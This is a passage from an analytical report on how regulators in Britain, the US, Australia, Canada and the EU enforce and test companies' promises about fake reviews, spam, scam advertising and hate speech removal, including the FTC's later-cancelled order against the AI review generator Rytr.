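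Fake reviews are also getting harder to recognise from their text. The CMA warned in March 2026 that AI can now write fluent and highly convincing ones, so a tester can no longer rely on clumsy wording. The best evidence is in data that only the companies have, such as which accounts reviewed the same unlikely set of products, and when.

### What the CMA has done without undertakings

Since 6 April 2025, the Act that gave the CMA its new powers has also made fake reviews unlawful, whatever their effect on consumers. The ban covers people who write or commission fakes, agents who offer them, sites that do too little against them, and anyone who publishes reviews in a misleading way. It also covers services that facilitate the trade, which might include social networks, though the CMA does not appear to have tried to apply it to one.

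The ban means the CMA no longer has to prove an effect on shoppers' decisions, but it didn't settle how much a site must do. The CMA's guidance on that question closely follows what Google promised: a clear policy, regular risk assessments, detection, investigation, action and evaluation. The undertakings therefore served as a model for the whole industry, which may turn out to matter more than their effect on Google. A court could still disagree with the CMA about what the law requires, as Travers Smith points out.

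The CMA gave businesses three months to adjust, then checked the websites of more than 100 of them. According to its *Online consumer reviews*, the CMA looked at whether each business had published a policy banning fake reviews and explained how it treated reviews written in return for a reward. In July 2025 it concluded that 54 might be falling short, and wrote to them. By March 2026 it had reported that 90%, or about 49 firms, had made changes and that 75% understood the rules better.

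The CMA got this result quickly by sending 54 letters. But a published policy is easy to fix, and fixing it passes only the first of the four tests. The CMA did not check whether any of the sites had fewer fake reviews. It had asked the firms to write back and explain their changes, so the 90% may rest on their own replies. The firms also faced a threat that Facebook did not face in 2020, because the CMA could now fine firms itself.

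On 26 March 2026 the CMA opened its five investigations into reviews. As the CMA describes them, the questions are:

- whether Autotrader left out one-star reviews that Feefo had moderated
- whether the funeral company Dignity asked its staff to write positive reviews
- whether Just Eat's rating system inflated the scores of some restaurants and grocers
- whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews

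The CMA's *Just Eat* (2026) set September 2026 for the next update on that case. In mid-October Cochrane reported that all five investigations were continuing and that more news was expected in the coming months.

The CMA's new powers have worked faster on prices. The CMA opened eight cases about online pricing in November 2025 and had settled seven of them by October 2026. In November 2026 the CMA (2026) provisionally found that the ticket site viagogo had not shown customers the full price upfront. Misleading reviews are harder to prove because that takes internal records and a view on what counts as misleading, while anyone can see whether a page shows the full price. So the new powers will probably shorten review cases less than they have shortened pricing cases.

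The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the CMA may still accept undertakings from businesses that cooperate, as it did with Google, and advises that the CMA increasingly checks whether a policy works as well as whether it exists. As the CMA has described them, none of the five investigations covers whether a large platform did enough to keep out fake reviews bought by third parties. That was the central question in the Google and Amazon cases, and no British court or regulator has yet ruled on it.

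## US orders on fake reviews, and the one that was withdrawn

In the United States, the FTC has used consent orders against companies that write, hide or generate reviews, whereas the British undertakings bind the platforms that publish reviews. The three orders discussed here were against a skincare brand whose staff reviewed its own products, a clothing retailer that hid bad reviews, and Rytr, a small company whose AI tool wrote reviews on request. The Rytr order was set to last twenty years, but the FTC cancelled it after 371 days.

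### Sunday Riley: no payment for a first offence

The retailer Sephora sells Sunday Riley's skincare products on its website, where customers can review them. The FTC alleged that between November 2015 and August 2017 managers at Sunday Riley, including the chief executive of the same name, posted reviews there from fake accounts and asked other employees to do the same. After Sephora removed some of the fake reviews, the skincare company allegedly got a VPN account to hide its online activity. The FTC began to investigate when a whistleblower's copy of an internal email appeared on Reddit, according to Fortune (2019).

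The FTC announced a settlement with Sunday Riley Modern Skincare in October 2019 and made it final in November 2020. The company paid no money and did not admit wrongdoing. The order bars the company and Riley personally from misrepresenting who wrote a review, and requires them to disclose any connection with a reviewer that customers would not expect. They must also explain these duties to staff and collect signed acknowledgements. According to the Federal Register's *Sunday Riley Modern Skincare, LLC; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2019), the order lasts twenty years but schedules only one compliance report, a year after it takes effect.

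The commissioners approved the Sunday Riley order by three votes to two, and argued mostly about whether it should have made the company pay. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2020) wrote for the majority, in *In re Sunday Riley Modern Skincare, LLC*, that it would be hard to calculate the company's gains in a way that would stand up in court, and that the effort might cost more than it was worth. They expected penalties of up to $42,530 for each future violation to deter Riley and others. Chopra (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, replied that little had changed for the company, which Sephora still stocked and United Airlines still promoted. He cited a 2011 case in which the FTC collected $250,000 from a seller of DVDs over undisclosed paid reviews, or about 5% of the sales it traced to those reviewers.

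Chopra had the better argument about money, because the fact that the exact sum was hard to find is a poor reason to ask for nothing. The majority was probably right that the order would restrain this company. If a court counted each fake review as a violation, ten could cost $425,300, and Riley could be personally liable. But other companies could see that a first offence cost nothing. Consumer Reports, a US consumer group that Chopra quoted, compared the settlement to a "Get Out of Jail Free" card.

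### Fashion Nova: refunds three years later

From late 2015 to mid-November 2019, the online clothing retailer Fashion Nova automatically published four- and five-star reviews, according to RetailWire's *FTC Issuing $2.4M in Refunds After Fashion Nova Hid Negative Online Reviews* (2025). The FTC alleged that the company suppressed reviews with lower ratings. In the final order, which the FTC (2022) approved 4–0, Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million and must publish every review of the products it currently sells, except those that are obscene, sexually explicit, racist, unlawful or irrelevant.

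The Fashion Nova case was the FTC's first about hiding bad reviews. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Fashion Nova to pay $4.2M to settle claims* reported that the FTC also wrote to warn ten companies that manage reviews for other businesses. The FTC did not send refunds until January 2025, when 148,351 customers received nearly $2.4 million, or about $16 each.

An outsider could test Fashion Nova's compliance cheaply by having twenty people each buy something they dislike, leave an honest two-star review and check whether it appears. If the company were hiding half of its bad reviews, all twenty would appear only about one time in a million. If it were hiding a tenth, all twenty would appear about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), so detecting a smaller breach would take more reviews.

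### What silence means

The FTC's public summary of *In the Matter of Sunday Riley Modern Skincare, LLC* ends with the approval of the order in November 2020. That could mean the company has obeyed the order, or that nobody has looked closely enough to find a breach.

The FTC does little routine checking of Sunday Riley's compliance. The only scheduled report was due in late 2021, and the company wrote it itself. For the other nineteen years, the company has to notify the FTC only of certain events, and the FTC decides whether to look further. It can look very closely. Under the Rytr order, for example, it could demand records within ten days and send staff to pose as customers. But the Sunday Riley scheme came to light through a leak, after Sephora had caught only part of it, and a repeat would probably be discovered only through another leak.

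Even so, I would guess that the company has complied, because Riley risks her own money and every employee who signed an acknowledgement is a potential witness. But I am inferring this from their incentives, and silence adds very little evidence.

It is even harder to judge whether the orders reduced fake reviews, because the conduct had apparently ended before each settlement. The FTC's allegations cover conduct up to August 2017 for Sunday Riley and November 2019 for Fashion Nova, both more than two years before the companies settled. Rytr had also dropped its review tool by the time the FTC announced that case. A study comparing reviews just before and just after any of these orders would therefore probably find no change. The orders could still have stopped the conduct from returning, but showing that would require a comparison with companies that had signed no order. None of the orders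 requires anyone to count fake or missing reviews.

### What Rytr sold

Rytr's subscribers could generate 43 kinds of text, such as emails, blog posts and product descriptions, and from April 2021 these included "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user typed in a few words, picked a tone and received up to three drafts, for which the tool made up the other details. When one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", it produced a review in which a delighted owner said their dog smelled better and shed less. Another user asked for a review of a roofing company and received one whose supposed author was "a roofer by trade".

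Unlimited use cost $29 a month. The FTC counted 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of nearly one a minute. Even if every request returned three drafts, that subscriber made more than 400 requests a day. Another generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services.

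The FTC accused Rytr of supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Under this old legal theory, a supplier is liable for giving others the tools to deceive. The FTC also called the service unfair, which in US law means it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the benefits.

Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC announced the proposed order on 25 September 2024 and made it final on 16 December, both times by three votes to two. The *Decision and Order* banned Rytr from selling or advertising any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews. Rytr paid nothing and had to send one compliance report after a year.

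The ban was narrow. Rytr could keep its other tools and still sell a general writing assistant that would write a review on request. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups wanted the FTC to make Rytr restrict requests plainly meant for bulk reviews. The FTC (2024) declined because it considered the ban broad enough. A subscriber who wanted 10,000 fake reviews could presumably have used some other AI system, so even perfect compliance would have done little to reduce their number.

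### The dissents

Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, thought that Rytr had not broken the law. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) accepted that a supplier can be liable if its product has no real use except deception, or if it passes on misleading marketing material. A supplier of a product with honest uses can be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive. He argued that Rytr fitted none of these descriptions, since a customer could use the tool to draft an honest review. Under the FTC's theory, he wrote, the makers of pencils, paper and printers would be equally liable. He also pointed out that the FTC had not identified any published review that Rytr's tool had written.

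Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, added that even an inaccurate draft could be useful. A dog owner who read the invented line about shedding might remember that their own dog was shedding more, and correct the draft to say so. She also objected to using settlements to advance legal claims that a court would probably reject. Other companies read settlements and change their behaviour out of fear, although no judge has tested the legal theory.

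Supporters of the order doubted that Rytr's customers were honest reviewers. Smith (2024) argued in *The Growing AI Conundrum*, written for the watchdog group Truth in Advertising, that consumers have no economic reason to pay for help with their own honest reviews, and that Rytr seemed to market the tool to companies and marketers. Industry groups complained that the case threatened every maker of general-purpose tools. The FTC answered that it was "narrowly focused on the facts" and did not outlaw review generators as such.

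The usage figures strengthen the supporters' case. No honest customer needs 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month, and one subscriber with a business email address generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. Rytr arguably had reason to suspect what such customers were doing. But the FTC did not allege that Rytr knew, and it did not match any draft to a published review. The case that the tool was harmful was therefore much stronger than the legal case the FTC set out.

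### The order cancelled

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and made Ferguson the FTC's chairman. In July the White House told the FTC, in its AI Action Plan, to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). This was the first time the FTC had acted on that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

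The vote was 2–0. Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were by then the only members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Ferguson was the only one of the five 2024 commissioners still serving.

In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC gave two reasons for the withdrawal. It said that the complaint did not describe a breach of the law, for much the same reasons Ferguson and Holyoak had given in 2024, and that an order with no breach behind it burdens innovation without benefiting consumers. The FTC can reopen an order because the facts or the law have changed, or because the public interest requires it. Here it relied on the public interest and cited no new facts about Rytr. It described the heavy users as having generated "hundreds or even thousands of reviews", although the complaint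 had listed one with more than 83,000.

Cancelling the order was also quick. The FTC normally has to notify the company and allow it thirty days to answer, but Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived that right. Rytr's only scheduled compliance report was due on 16 December, six days before the cancellation. The cancellation order does not mention the report, so the public cannot tell whether Rytr filed it.

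### Was the FTC right to cancel it?

The best argument for cancelling the order is legal. A regulator should not hold a company to a twenty-year ban if it believes the company did nothing unlawful, even if the company agreed to the ban. Small companies sometimes agree because fighting the case would cost more than accepting the ban. FTC consumer-protection director Christopher Mufarrige also argued that it is wrong to condemn a technology merely because someone could misuse it.

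The argument about innovation is much weaker. The order banned one of Rytr's 43 products, which the company had already withdrawn from sale, and it bound nobody else. Holyoak's worry about the effect on other developers has some merit, but the FTC could have addressed it by stating publicly that it no longer accepted the theory.

In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025), the group's director of AI and privacy, Ben Winters, objected that the decision "puts tech company profits over people". I think the decision's effect on other orders is the more serious objection. A company that expects a friendlier administration now has a reason to sign whatever the current one wants and wait for the next one to cancel it. If two commissioners can cancel an order with the company's consent, its stated term is a poor guide to how long it will bind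 the company.

The settlement made the order easier to withdraw, because the allegations had never been tested and the FTC's new leadership could declare that they had never amounted to a breach. A ruling after a trial and an appeal would have been much harder to dismiss. If a court had issued the order, the FTC would also have needed a judge's agreement to end it.

Despite the cancellation, the FTC said it would still pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, and cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay as an example. But the Action Plan's instruction covers every final order, so in principle it also applies to the FTC's long privacy orders against Facebook and Twitter, if the agency decides that they burden AI.

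### The rule that replaced the argument

In August 2024, a month before the Rytr case, the FTC unanimously adopted a rule against fake reviews, including AI-written ones. Ferguson and Holyoak both voted for it. The rule took effect that October, too late to apply to Rytr's earlier conduct. It lets the FTC seek penalties from a company that knowingly breaks it, even for a first offence, which largely fills the gap Chopra complained about in the Sunday Riley case.

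The FTC warned companies about possible breaches of the rule in the same week that it cancelled the Rytr order, according to Mondaq (2025). Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the two steps as a shift away from the makers of tools and towards the businesses that publish fake reviews. That shift is defensible, since the publisher is the one who deceives the shopper. But it requires the FTC to find publishers one at a time, while Rytr's records already showed which subscribers were generating reviews by the thousand.

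A warning letter carries no penalty unless the FTC follows it up. The rule should still outlast any single order, because the FTC can repeal it only through a formal public process. A new administration that disliked the rule could more easily leave it in place and bring few cases.

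## Spam messages and scam advertisements: Australia, Canada and Britain

Spam is easier to police than fake reviews because it is easy to check whether a marketing message has a working unsubscribe link, and the sender usually knows who received it. Companies also control their own messages, whereas Facebook and Google were promising to control what other people posted. Promises about spam should therefore be among the easiest to keep, and Australia's regulator publishes enough information to show how often companies have broken them.

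### Fines, promises and consultants in Australia

Under Australia's Spam Act 2003, a business needs a person's consent before it sends them marketing, and each message must include accurate contact details and a way to unsubscribe. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) enforces the Act and can take a company to the Federal Court. More often, it issues an infringement notice, a fine that it sets itself, and at the same time accepts the company's court-enforceable undertaking to change. Google and Amazon, by contrast, paid nothing when they gave their undertakings in Britain.

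The undertakings follow a standard pattern. According to ACMA's *Webull and Wine Collective breach spam laws* (2023), both companies had to appoint independent consultants to review their practices, make improvements, train staff and report any further breaches while the undertakings lasted. Chambers' *The latest prosecutions under the Spam Act* explains that the betting company PointsBet also had to write a plan for carrying out its consultant's advice and report to ACMA every six months. This arrangement is more useful than a checklist of promised measures because the consultant has to find out why the company broke the law.

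The table shows some of the main cases, mostly from ACMA's *Infringement notices*. The last column covers spam fines up to January 2026, plus a later one against the betting company Tabcorp.

| Company | Date of first fine | Fine (A$) | Undertaking | Later spam fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude (consumer credit) | July 2022 | 1.55 million | Yes | 3.96 million, January 2026 |
| Binance Australia (cryptocurrency) | November 2022 | 2 million | Yes | None |
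| Commonwealth Bank | June 2023 | 3.55 million | Yes | 7.5 million, August 2024 |
| DoorDash (food delivery) | August 2023 | 2 million | Yes | None |
| Uber (rides and food delivery) | September 2023 | 412,500 | No | None |
| Tabcorp (betting) | April 2025 | 4 million | Yes | Part of a 2.7 million penalty, 2026 |
| Betfair (betting) | June 2025 | 871,660 | Yes | None |

ACMA fined DoorDash and Uber within about a month of each other, both for sending marketing without consent and for sending it without a working way to unsubscribe. Only DoorDash gave an undertaking, but neither company has had another spam fine. Two companies are too few to prove much, but the fine or the publicity may have been enough without an undertaking.

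The fines bear little relation to the number of messages. Betfair sent 154 offending emails and texts, all to VIP customers, according to ACMA's *Action on scams, spam and telemarketing* (2025), and paid about A$5,660 for each. The Commonwealth Bank paid about five cents a message in 2023 and about four cents in 2024.

### The Commonwealth Bank's second breach

The bank's first fine was for 65 million emails. More than 61 million of them made customers log in to unsubscribe, which the law generally forbids, and another 4 million had a broken unsubscribe link. Commonwealth Bank (2023) blamed most of this on a November 2021 update to its terms and conditions, which accidentally removed wording the bank relied on for a temporary exemption. But ACMA had warned the bank early on of a possible problem, and the bank's response had not worked, according to ACMA's *Commonwealth Bank penalised $3.55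 million for spam breaches* (2023). In June 2023 the bank gave a three-year undertaking to have its electronic marketing independently reviewed, train staff and report regularly on compliance.

Sixteen months later, ACMA announced a second, larger case against the bank. Between November 2022 and April 2024 the bank had sent more than 170 million marketing messages with no way to unsubscribe, including 34.8 million to people who had not consented or had withdrawn their consent. The messages promoted insurance, credit, loans or the bank itself, but the bank had wrongly classified them as non-commercial, according to ACMA's *Commonwealth Bank pays $7.5m for more spam breaches* (2024).

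The second breach therefore began about seven months before the first undertaking and continued for about ten months after it. ACMA has not published a monthly breakdown, but if the bank sent the messages at a steady rate, it sent more than 90 million while the undertaking was in force.

It is less certain that those messages broke the undertaking. ACMA's *Enforceable undertaking* (2023) counts a message as commercial only if it was sent through the bank's "Customer Engagement Engine", its main marketing system, or a replacement. ACMA did not say which system sent the 170 million. A bank might well use a different system for what it regards as service notices, so the messages could have broken the law without falling under this definition.

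The two faults were also different. Someone who checked only the unsubscribe links in the bank's marketing emails could have missed millions of messages that the bank had never treated as marketing. But the bank had promised a review of its electronic marketing practices, and a thorough reviewer would surely ask how the bank decides which messages count as marketing. The bank either received advice on this too late, did not act on it or never received it, and in any case the undertaking did not stop the breach promptly.

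ACMA promised in 2023 that it would "not hesitate to take further action", and it did act, unlike the CMA after Facebook broke its commitments. It fined the bank again and accepted an "expanded" three-year undertaking, but announced no court action to enforce the first one. A court can impose up to A$626,000 a day for spam, or A$3.13 million a day on a company with a prior record. At the higher rate, the A$7.5 million fine is less than the maximum penalty for two and a half days of a breach that lasted about eighteen months.

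Commonwealth Bank (2024) apologised, appointed an executive to lead a review of its customer messages and promised to carry out whatever the new consultant recommended. Under ACMA's *Regulatory guide No. 1* (2023), the regulator generally considers whether a company is likely to keep an undertaking before accepting it. The bank's record gave reason to doubt that it would, so the second undertaking needed to be backed by either a much stricter check or a court case. ACMA did at least ask the bank to add resources and improve its governance.

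### How many companies offended again

ACMA's *Regulatory guide No. 1* lists 30 spam undertakings up to mid-2025 from 29 companies, because the Commonwealth Bank gave two. ACMA has since taken further action over spam against three of the 29 companies (10%): the Commonwealth Bank, Latitude and Tabcorp.

Tabcorp is a doubtful case because it may have broken the spam rules before it gave its spam undertaking in May 2025. According to ACMA's *TAB pays $2.7m for telemarketing and spam breaches*, Tabcorp reported to ACMA in 2025 that it had sent more than 217,000 marketing messages over 16 days to customers who had unsubscribed from particular channels. ACMA did not say when those 16 days were. Without Tabcorp, the share falls to 7% (2 ÷ 29).

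Some of the other companies have had little time to offend again. Of the 23 companies that gave their first undertaking before 2024, two (9%) offended again. All of these figures rest on few cases, and one more would add three to four percentage points.

ACMA can also count only the breaches it finds, so the true share could be much higher. But it watches companies under an undertaking more closely than others, which makes them look worse by comparison. For example, Latitude sent more than 2.3 million marketing messages without accurate contact details between March 2024 and April 2025, and 344,416 of them also had no working way to unsubscribe. ACMA identified these breaches through the compliance reports that Latitude had to send under its 2022 undertaking, according to ACMA's *Latitude Finance pays $3.96m for more spam breaches* (2026).

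Counting companies also gives a small firm's few hundred texts the same weight as a bank's 170 million emails. The three repeat offenders are all large businesses, and measured by messages the record is far worse than 10%. The count leaves out other kinds of breach too. Telstra, Australia's largest telecoms company, has given only one spam undertaking, but ACMA also lists eight that it gave under the Telecommunications Act between 2018 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, ACMA penalised Telstra over billing, identity checks and emergency calls. Each undertaking may have fixed one fault without making the company more careful in general.

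There is also no baseline to compare the 10% with, because ACMA has fined very few companies, Uber among them, for spam without also accepting an undertaking.

ACMA's penalty totals do not suggest that other companies have been deterred. In October 2024 it reported over A$20 million in spam penalties over the previous eighteen months, and in April 2026 it reported A$10.6 million. But the Commonwealth Bank's two fines made up about A$11 million of the first total, and without them the two totals are roughly equal.

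### Canada: Plenty of Fish and a missing follow-up

The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) enforces Canada's anti-spam law. Its staff can agree to an undertaking with a company. The undertaking sets out what the company must do to comply and may include a payment.

The dating site Plenty of Fish gave one of the early undertakings in March 2015. For just over three months in 2014, it had sent registered users emails whose unsubscribe option was neither prominent nor easy to use. According to CRTC (2015), the company changed the option once it learned of the investigation, so it had fixed this fault before giving the undertaking. It paid C$48,000 and agreed to run a compliance programme with written policies, training, monitoring, audits and disciplinary procedures.

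The terms published in CRTC's *Undertaking* (2015) set no end date and do not require the company to use an outside consultant or report to the regulator. They say the undertaking fully resolves the case. The CRTC does not appear to have published any later check on whether the company ran the programme or whether its users could unsubscribe easily. An outsider could have tested the unsubscribe process in minutes by opening an account and trying to leave the mailing list.

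CRTC's *Enforcement actions* lists seven anti-spam undertakings between December 2021 and June 2024, including ones from the clothing retailer Gap, the security software company NortonLifeLock and the department store Hudson's Bay. None of the seven appears there again for spam. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because even if one company in ten offended again, as in Australia, a list of seven would show no repeats almost half the time (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48).

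The same list shows that settling with the CRTC does not always change a company's conduct. At least four companies that settled telemarketing cases, including Loyal Seal Windows & Doors and Ontario Home Protection, later settled another. Telemarketing falls under different rules, but the same regulator negotiated these settlements.

The consumer group PIAC told a parliamentary committee that the CRTC's enforcement was "very generous to offenders" and pointed out that only two published undertakings exceeded C$100,000 (openparliament.ca). Plenty of Fish paid less than 0.5% of the C$10 million maximum penalty for a single violation by a business. The committee noted how little of the enforcement was public, according to First Reference's *CASL enforcement*. CRTC (2026) lists 11 warning or information letters and 96 demands for documents between October 2025 and March 2026, but no undertakings.

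### Britain: what platforms promised about scam advertisements

With scam advertising, platforms again have to control other people's conduct, but here those people pay the platform. Reuters obtained internal documents showing that Meta had projected 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, according to *Big Tech must tackle scam ads or face fines*, a Which? article (Lipson, 2026). Meta said the documents gave a "selective" view.

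The main British promise is the Online Fraud Charter, which the government published on 30 November 2023. Its signatories include Amazon, eBay, Facebook, Instagram, Google, YouTube, Microsoft, TikTok and X. In the UK government's *Online Fraud Charter 2023* (2023), they agreed to act within six months, by the end of May 2024. The companies that sell advertising agreed, among other things, to:

- verify new advertisers
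- confirm that UK-regulated financial companies have authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) before showing their advertisements
- screen advertisements for suspicious content, and check whether the links in them change later

The promise about financial advertisers is unusually easy to test, because the FCA decides which firms are authorised and publishes warnings about those that operate without authorisation. Other promises are much vaguer. On reporting, for example, a company could merely "move towards developing" a simple way to report fraudulent advertisements.

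The Charter is a voluntary code, and a taskforce chaired by a Home Office minister was to hold the companies to account. The Charter lets each company decide which actions suit its business, and the companies did not have to publish figures on how many scam advertisements they showed.

### What the tests found

In November 2024, a year after the Online Fraud Charter, Which? commissioned a survey of 2,068 adults. Its report, *A Year On from the Online Fraud Charter*, says that 253 of them had lost money to an online scam in the previous year, which suggests that 6.6 million people across Britain had. Of the victims surveyed, 74% had lost money on a platform that had signed the Charter. Which? concluded that the Charter was failing to protect people.

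The survey shows that the problem remained large, but it does not show whether the Charter had reduced it. Which? had no comparable survey from before the Charter, and about half of the year the survey asked about fell before the deadline for action. Signatories' sites are so widely used that most victims would have been on them anyway. The survey also covered far more than advertising. Among victims, 62% had bought goods that never arrived or were not as described, while 22% had lost money to investment scams.

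In October 2026 Which? published a test that matched the promise much more closely. Its researchers searched the public advertising libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for the firms named in 300 recent or recently updated FCA warnings. Lipson (2026), in *Scams in plain sight*, reported that dozens of the firms had been able to advertise on at least one of the platforms at some point.

One was Private Market Unlock, which offered supposed investments in SpaceX. It advertised on Meta's platforms from 21 May to 8 June 2026, and its advertisements reached 5,457 people in Britain. They ran for three days after the FCA published its warning on 5 June, though the Charter already required Meta to check for authorisation before showing any of them. The firm had labelled its page as belonging to a "gaming video creator", and a platform that checks only advertisers who describe themselves as financial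 companies will miss firms that lie about their business.

Another was Coverfast, also called TempDrive, which sold car insurance and appeared in all three libraries. The FCA first warned about it in 2022 and updated the warning in late June 2026, but its advertisements still appeared in Google's search results on 18 July. The FCA calls it a "clone firm" because it impersonates two genuine companies. A clone might pass a check of names against the FCA's register, so the platform also has to confirm that the advertiser works for the company it names.

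The test does not measure how common such advertisements are. Which? began with firms that the FCA had already caught, gave no exact count, and included advertisements from any date, so some may have predated the Charter. Most of the advertisers had run their advertisements before the FCA warned about them, and the platforms had removed some. But the Charter's promise about financial advertisers had no exception for firms that the FCA had not yet noticed. The two examples from 2026 are enough to show that Meta and Google were not keeping that promise reliably two years after the deadline.

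The FCA does not appear to have published a test of its own. Meta told Which? that scam advertisements on its platforms had fallen by more than 50%. That would be an outcome measure, but nobody outside the company can check it. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 26% more investment fraud cases in 2025. Both figures could be accurate, because the banks' count includes frauds that began outside Meta's platforms, but the rise in cases is no evidence that victims were any safer.

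### Ofcom's proposals for binding rules

Britain's Online Safety Act passed in 2023, but its duties on fraudulent advertising still depend on codes of practice from Ofcom, the communications regulator. In May 2026 the consumer group Which? and the campaigner Martin Lewis complained in a letter on MoneySavingExpert (2026) that repeated delays would leave people unprotected until 2027 at the earliest.

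Ofcom published draft codes with nearly 40 measures on 10 July 2026. Platforms would have to ban accounts that post scam advertisements and make the advertisements easier to report (Ofcom, 2026). They would also have to ensure that anyone advertising banking or investments is legally allowed to do so, for example through registration with the FCA, according to SCL's *Ofcom says categorised services must tackle scam advertising online*. This largely repeats what platforms promised in the Charter, but this time they could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Meta is already in court to reduce the fines that Ofcom can impose.

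Another proposed measure would make platforms check that people who open advertising accounts work for the business they claim to represent, which addresses the clone firms. Neither measure would cover ordinary posts, because the draft codes apply only to paid advertising (PPC Land, *Ofcom proposes scam ad code*, 2026). A fraudster who fails the new checks could therefore move to unpaid posts or groups, which fall under the Act's other rules. Ofcom's consultation closed on 2 October, five days before Which? published its test. The final codes are due by mid-2027, about three years after the Charter's deadline.

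## The EU hate speech code: one promise tested repeatedly in the same way

Britain's Online Fraud Charter came with no regular test. The EU's code of conduct on hate speech is also voluntary, but the European Commission tested it seven times between 2016 and 2022, using the same basic method each time, and published each company's scores.

### A voluntary code with a law in the background

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube launched the code with the European Commission on 31 May 2016. The Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016) committed them to review the majority of valid notices of illegal hate speech in less than 24 hours, and to remove or block the content "if necessary". Illegal hate speech meant public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, which a 2008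 EU decision required member countries to make a crime. The companies would check a reported post against their own rules first, and against national law only where necessary.

The code was "not a legal document", according to a Q&A published by EUbusiness, and it set no penalties. The Commission relied instead on the prospect of legislation. When the first test went badly in December 2016, it said the companies "will need to do more", and Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner, warned them to improve quickly if they wanted to show that a law was unnecessary.

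Germany made the warning more credible. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes how the German justice ministry formed its own task force with Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and paid a youth-protection group to test the companies' promises in three rounds. The results varied widely between companies. In June 2017 Germany passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that handled complaints badly.

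Bargaining under a threat has drawbacks. The Commission and the companies settled the terms between themselves, and two digital-rights groups, Access Now and EDRi, left the wider talks in protest. Because the companies apply their own rules first, they may also remove lawful posts under official pressure without a court considering them. The tests counted illegal posts that stayed up but didn't check for wrongly removed lawful posts, so they can't show how often this happened.

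### How the test worked

For six or seven weeks, civil-society groups and a few public bodies looked for posts they judged illegal and reported them to the companies, usually through the tools available to any user. Some groups had "trusted flagger" status, which gave them a separate reporting channel that they often used if a company ignored their first notice. The monitors recorded how fast the company assessed each notice, whether it removed the post and whether it replied.

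The Commission published a factsheet after each round. The first four, published yearly from 2016 to 2019, have the same title. The others are the *5th evaluation of the Code of Conduct* (2020), the *6th evaluation of the Code of Conduct* (2021) and the *7th evaluation of the Code of Conduct* (2022).

| Round | Notices | Assessed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28.2% |
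| March to May 2017 | 2,575 | 51.4% | 59.1% |
| November to December 2017 | 2,982 | 81.7% | 70% |
| November to December 2018 | 4,392 | 88.9% | 71.7% |
| November to December 2019 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% |
| March to April 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% |
| March to May 2022 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The companies had promised to review a majority of notices within a day. On average they missed that target in the first round and barely met it in the second, when Twitter and YouTube were still below half. From the third round on, every company with a published score met it. The companies never got much better at replying to the people who reported posts. On average, they replied to between 60% and 69% of notices in each of the last five rounds.

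### Why the figures rose

Most of the improvement came in the first year or so. Facebook removed 28.3% of reported posts in the first round and 79.8% in the third. The Commission said the companies had hired more reviewers and made reporting easier. Publishing each company's scores probably helped too, since the companies could see how they compared with their rivals.

The German law may also have contributed. Germany passed it between the second and third rounds, and its main duties took effect in January 2018, a few weeks after the third round ended. But the improvement reached well beyond Germany. Between those two rounds, the removal rate rose from 80.1% to 100% on notices from Germany, and from 17.2% to 73.8% on notices from Spain, which had no such law. This comparison doesn't show that the threat of legislation was unimportant, because the national samples are small, Germany had little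 room left to improve, and the companies may have feared that other countries would copy the law.

Twitter improved much less than the other platforms. It removed 19.1% of reported posts in the first round and never removed as many as half, although it met the 24-hour target from the third round on. The code set no target for removals, so Twitter was keeping the code's only numerical promise while leaving most of the reported posts online.

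### Why they fell again

Some of the fall in the removal rate after 2019 comes from a change in who did the testing. In the 2019 round, one Lithuanian gay-rights group sent 1,002 of the 4,364 notices, and the companies removed 94.1% of the posts reported from Lithuania. Without that group, the 2019 removal rate would have been about 64% instead of 71% ((0.71 × 4,364 − 0.941 × 1,002) ÷ 3,362 ≈ 0.64). The same adjustment lowers the 2021 rate from 62.5% to about 60.5%. With both adjustments, the rate fell by less than four percentage points between the two rounds, instead of 8.5.

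The rest of the fall mainly affected reports from ordinary users. In 2019 the companies' removal rate was 16.2 percentage points higher for posts reported by trusted flaggers than for posts reported through the public tools. By 2022 the gap was 25.4 points. Given the number of notices sent through each channel, these gaps imply that the removal rate fell from about 64% to 58% for ordinary reports and rose from about 80% to 83% for trusted flaggers.

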